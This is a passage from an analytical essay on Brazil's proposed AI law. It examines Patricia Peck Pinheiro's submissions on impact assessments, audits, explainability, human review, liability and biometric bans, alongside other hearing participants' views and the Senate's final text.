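The company then returns to the first step on the planned date, or sooner if the process or the technology changes. For hiring software, the second step might cover an employer who decides whom to dismiss using a tool meant for sorting applicants. The word "accepted" in the fifth step is the weak point, because the submission doesn't say how much remaining risk a company may accept. Without a stricter rule from the regulator, a company could record a serious danger and carry on.

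The signatories also distinguished two kinds of impact assessment. One would cover a system's ethics and transparency during both its design and its use, and the other is the data protection report that already exists under the LGPD. The results of these assessments might lead a hospital to change its software, reassign tasks or train its doctors to recognise when the system's advice is unreliable. The signatories wanted the law to describe the assessments expressly and in detail, but to require them only where the risk was high. The Senate's text also requires an impact assessment only for high-risk systems.

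Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, a research institute on internet and society, told the October hearing that such assessments must not become a mere checklist for companies. She wanted each system examined thoroughly before it reaches the market and monitored afterwards. Peck Pinheiro's repeated assessments meet the demand for monitoring, but the thoroughness of the initial examination would depend on who checks the company's work.

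Among other duties, she wanted the law to require companies to have an AI governance programme, meaning policies and procedures for managing their own risks. She took the idea from the LGPD, which describes a similar programme for privacy. The AI law would give general guidelines but wouldn't prescribe particular documents or practices, so a small firm could do less paperwork than a bank. She didn't expect companies to act out of goodwill alone. The submission mentions research which found that developers generally ignore ethics codes unless someone can enforce them, so it also asks for inspections and educational measures.

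Peck Pinheiro also wanted the law to provide for audits. Outside auditors would have to prove their independence and technical knowledge, and the law would list the minimum points that an audit could examine. She wanted to protect trade secrets, but if a company refused to explain its system because doing so would reveal one, she would have allowed a specific audit, as the LGPD does. This is a sensible compromise because an auditor can look for discrimination in the source code without showing the code to competitors.

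### Explanations and human review

She wanted the law to guarantee that people can understand how a system reached its result, in a form that suits their abilities. Explanations also help developers find errors and bias. But she warned that for some kinds of AI, a duty to explain could reduce accuracy and performance out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases, she wanted to weigh explainability against users' fundamental rights and to establish rules on liability and accountability.

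Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, made this point more bluntly in October 2023, calling it a fiction that everything in AI can be turned into a fully traceable path or formula. Their point about complex models is reasonable, but "out of proportion" is a loose standard. A lender could claim that its most profitable model is the one it can't explain. The submission doesn't specify who would test that claim, though its audits could be used for this.

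Peck Pinheiro preferred "supervised autonomy", in which a person can always take over the system, to a system that needs a person to step in every time. She argued that a duty to intervene in all cases would stop AI from becoming more autonomous. She would have required intervention only in specific situations, such as bias or a conflict with fundamental rights.

Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, gave the October hearing an example that supports her position. He said he would send a robot to defuse a bomb even if it succeeded only 50% or 60% of the time and a human expert succeeded 90% of the time, because a failure would destroy a machine, not a person. The example applies less well to decisions about people. A rejected job applicant can't take over the system and may not know that it made a mistake. Supervised autonomy protects applicants only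 if someone at the company is watching the system, so applicants also need a way to ask for a review afterwards.

The submission relies partly on the LGPD for this, and quotes a paragraph requiring that a human being review automated decisions. That paragraph is not in force, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in 2019 and Congress let the veto stand. The LGPD still gives people a right to a review, but another machine may do it. The Senate's right to human review would therefore add a protection that the LGPD lacks. It is also consistent with her warning against requiring a human everywhere, because it covers only high-risk systems.

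### Who pays for the damage?

The signatories thought every AI system should have someone responsible for it, but they didn't choose among the manufacturer, the owner, the "AI agent", the user and third parties. They mentioned compulsory insurance. They also asked whether the law should give AI its own legal personality, but didn't answer.

The signatories' difficulty was that systems that learn can do things nobody planned. One of their examples is a robot called Gaak, from an experiment at a science centre in Rotherham, England. The researchers left it unsupervised for fifteen minutes, and it got out of its arena and reached a car park, where a car hit it. They note that such unpredictability might even release a company from liability, under a theory about risks nobody could have known of when the product was developed. That rule would favour developers, since the least predictable systems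 would carry the least legal risk for those selling them. The signatories raised it as a possibility but did not recommend it.

Pacheco's bill would make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems pay for damage even if they were not at fault, and for other systems it would presume their fault. Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence objected in October 2023 that a knife manufacturer isn't liable for a stabbing. Her comparison works when a buyer misuses a good product, but not when the product fails, as when a diagnostic system misses a tumour.

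The Senate dropped most of this scheme. Its text keeps consumer cases under the already strict consumer code and generally leaves other cases to the civil code. Judges must consider how autonomous and risky the system was. They must also shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes the case too hard to prove. This is closer to Peck Pinheiro's request for rules that don't make AI too expensive to develop or use, but it largely leaves the courts to decide her main question of who is responsible for what.

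### Too little law and too much

Peck Pinheiro argues that without specific rules, developers, manufacturers that put imported AI into their products, and consumers all face uncertainty. She says clear and flexible rules would attract investors to Brazil and lead companies to compete in new technology. But she warns that rules that go beyond what is necessary and proportionate would be "equally disastrous" and could even reverse the country's progress.

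She gave no investment figures for either half of her argument. FIEMG (2025) lends some support by agreeing that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty, but FIEMG is an industry federation with much the same interests as her clients. Her argument is also too general to settle many disputes, because almost everyone at the October hearing wanted rules that were neither too weak nor too strict, but they disagreed about how strict was too strict.

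Mattiuzzo's objection began with the bill's uniform list of rights. She did not oppose costly rules as such. She pointed out that seat belts restrict car makers and cost them money, and that people now accept that they make sense.

Estela Aranha, an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, argued that everyone should have the general rights, but that what a company must do to respect them should depend on how much its system affects people. If an algorithm sets a delivery worker's pay, for example, the worker must be able to find out what a job will pay. She added that the European AI law didn't need to create rights such as human review because Europeans already had them under their data protection law. Brazilians, she said, lacked many of these protections, and the 2019 veto supports her on human review.

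Aranha's answer is good in principle, but as Mattiuzzo complained, the bill gave companies little guidance on how to scale the duties. The Senate tied the most demanding rights to the high-risk class, which is easier for companies to follow.

Other rights advocates thought a law of principles would be too weak. Rodrigues called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, because clear duties can give companies legal certainty. Cynthia Picolo, who directs the public policy laboratory Lapin, wanted the law to put principles, rights and liability into practice. She also asked for duties Peck Pinheiro hadn't mentioned, such as disclosing AI systems' energy use. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), which Rodrigues recommended to the senators, calls for transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards, to avoid perpetuating structural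 discrimination. This resembles Peck Pinheiro's factory duties but has a different aim, since her examples were mostly about fraud and safety.

Some of these groups later accepted the Senate's compromise. Data Privacy Brasil, in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), supported Gomes's report of 28 November as an attempt to balance innovation with fundamental rights, but regretted the setbacks for workers.

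### Her objections in July 2024

Peck Pinheiro spoke to the committee again on 1 July 2024, this time with Gomes's draft in front of her, and she was more specific about the costs. Her speech is in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

Her most concrete worry about investment was that a regulator could move a system into a higher risk class after a company had paid for it. She said AI investments are large and take years to pay off, and a new classification could bring extra controls or even a ban. The draft gave companies a right to defend themselves, but she thought some uncertainty would remain. Still, a regulator has to be able to act when a system turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. A transition period would reduce the cost to companies while still allowing the regulator to change the class.

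Her main example was the ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, whose exceptions mainly served public security. She asked what would happen to shopping centres, banks, sports arenas and schools that already used facial recognition for their own protection. Since the year before, schools had invested heavily in security after attacks. She proposed either removing named technologies from the law and keeping only risk criteria, or adding exceptions for private security, carrying out contracts and protecting vulnerable people such as children.

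The problem was real for shops and arenas but less so for some of her other examples. A drone patrolling the edge of a farm is not usually watching a place open to the public and may not be identifying anyone. Her exceptions were also very broad. Mattiuzzo had explained in October that facial recognition trained mainly on white men often misidentifies black people, and Rodrigues had asked for a ban on its use in public security for that reason. A shopping centre's cameras can make the same mistake. Peck Pinheiro agreed that the law should guard against bias but didn't explain how her private exceptions would do so. The Senate kept the ban and didn't add her exceptions.

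She also found the draft too shallow on the minimum security developers should build in. She wanted the law to address risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, agreed that security should be part of the design from the start. He wanted the law to contain only what would still be true in five or ten years. By that test, the law should set a general duty of security and leave the list of attacks to rules that a regulator can update. Her objection to naming technologies supports the same approach.

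In this speech, she praised the committee's work as thorough and very well done, but thought the draft went into too much detail about particular technologies and not enough about built-in security. She has made no known statement on the bill since then, including on the text the Senate passed five months later or on the Chamber's delay.
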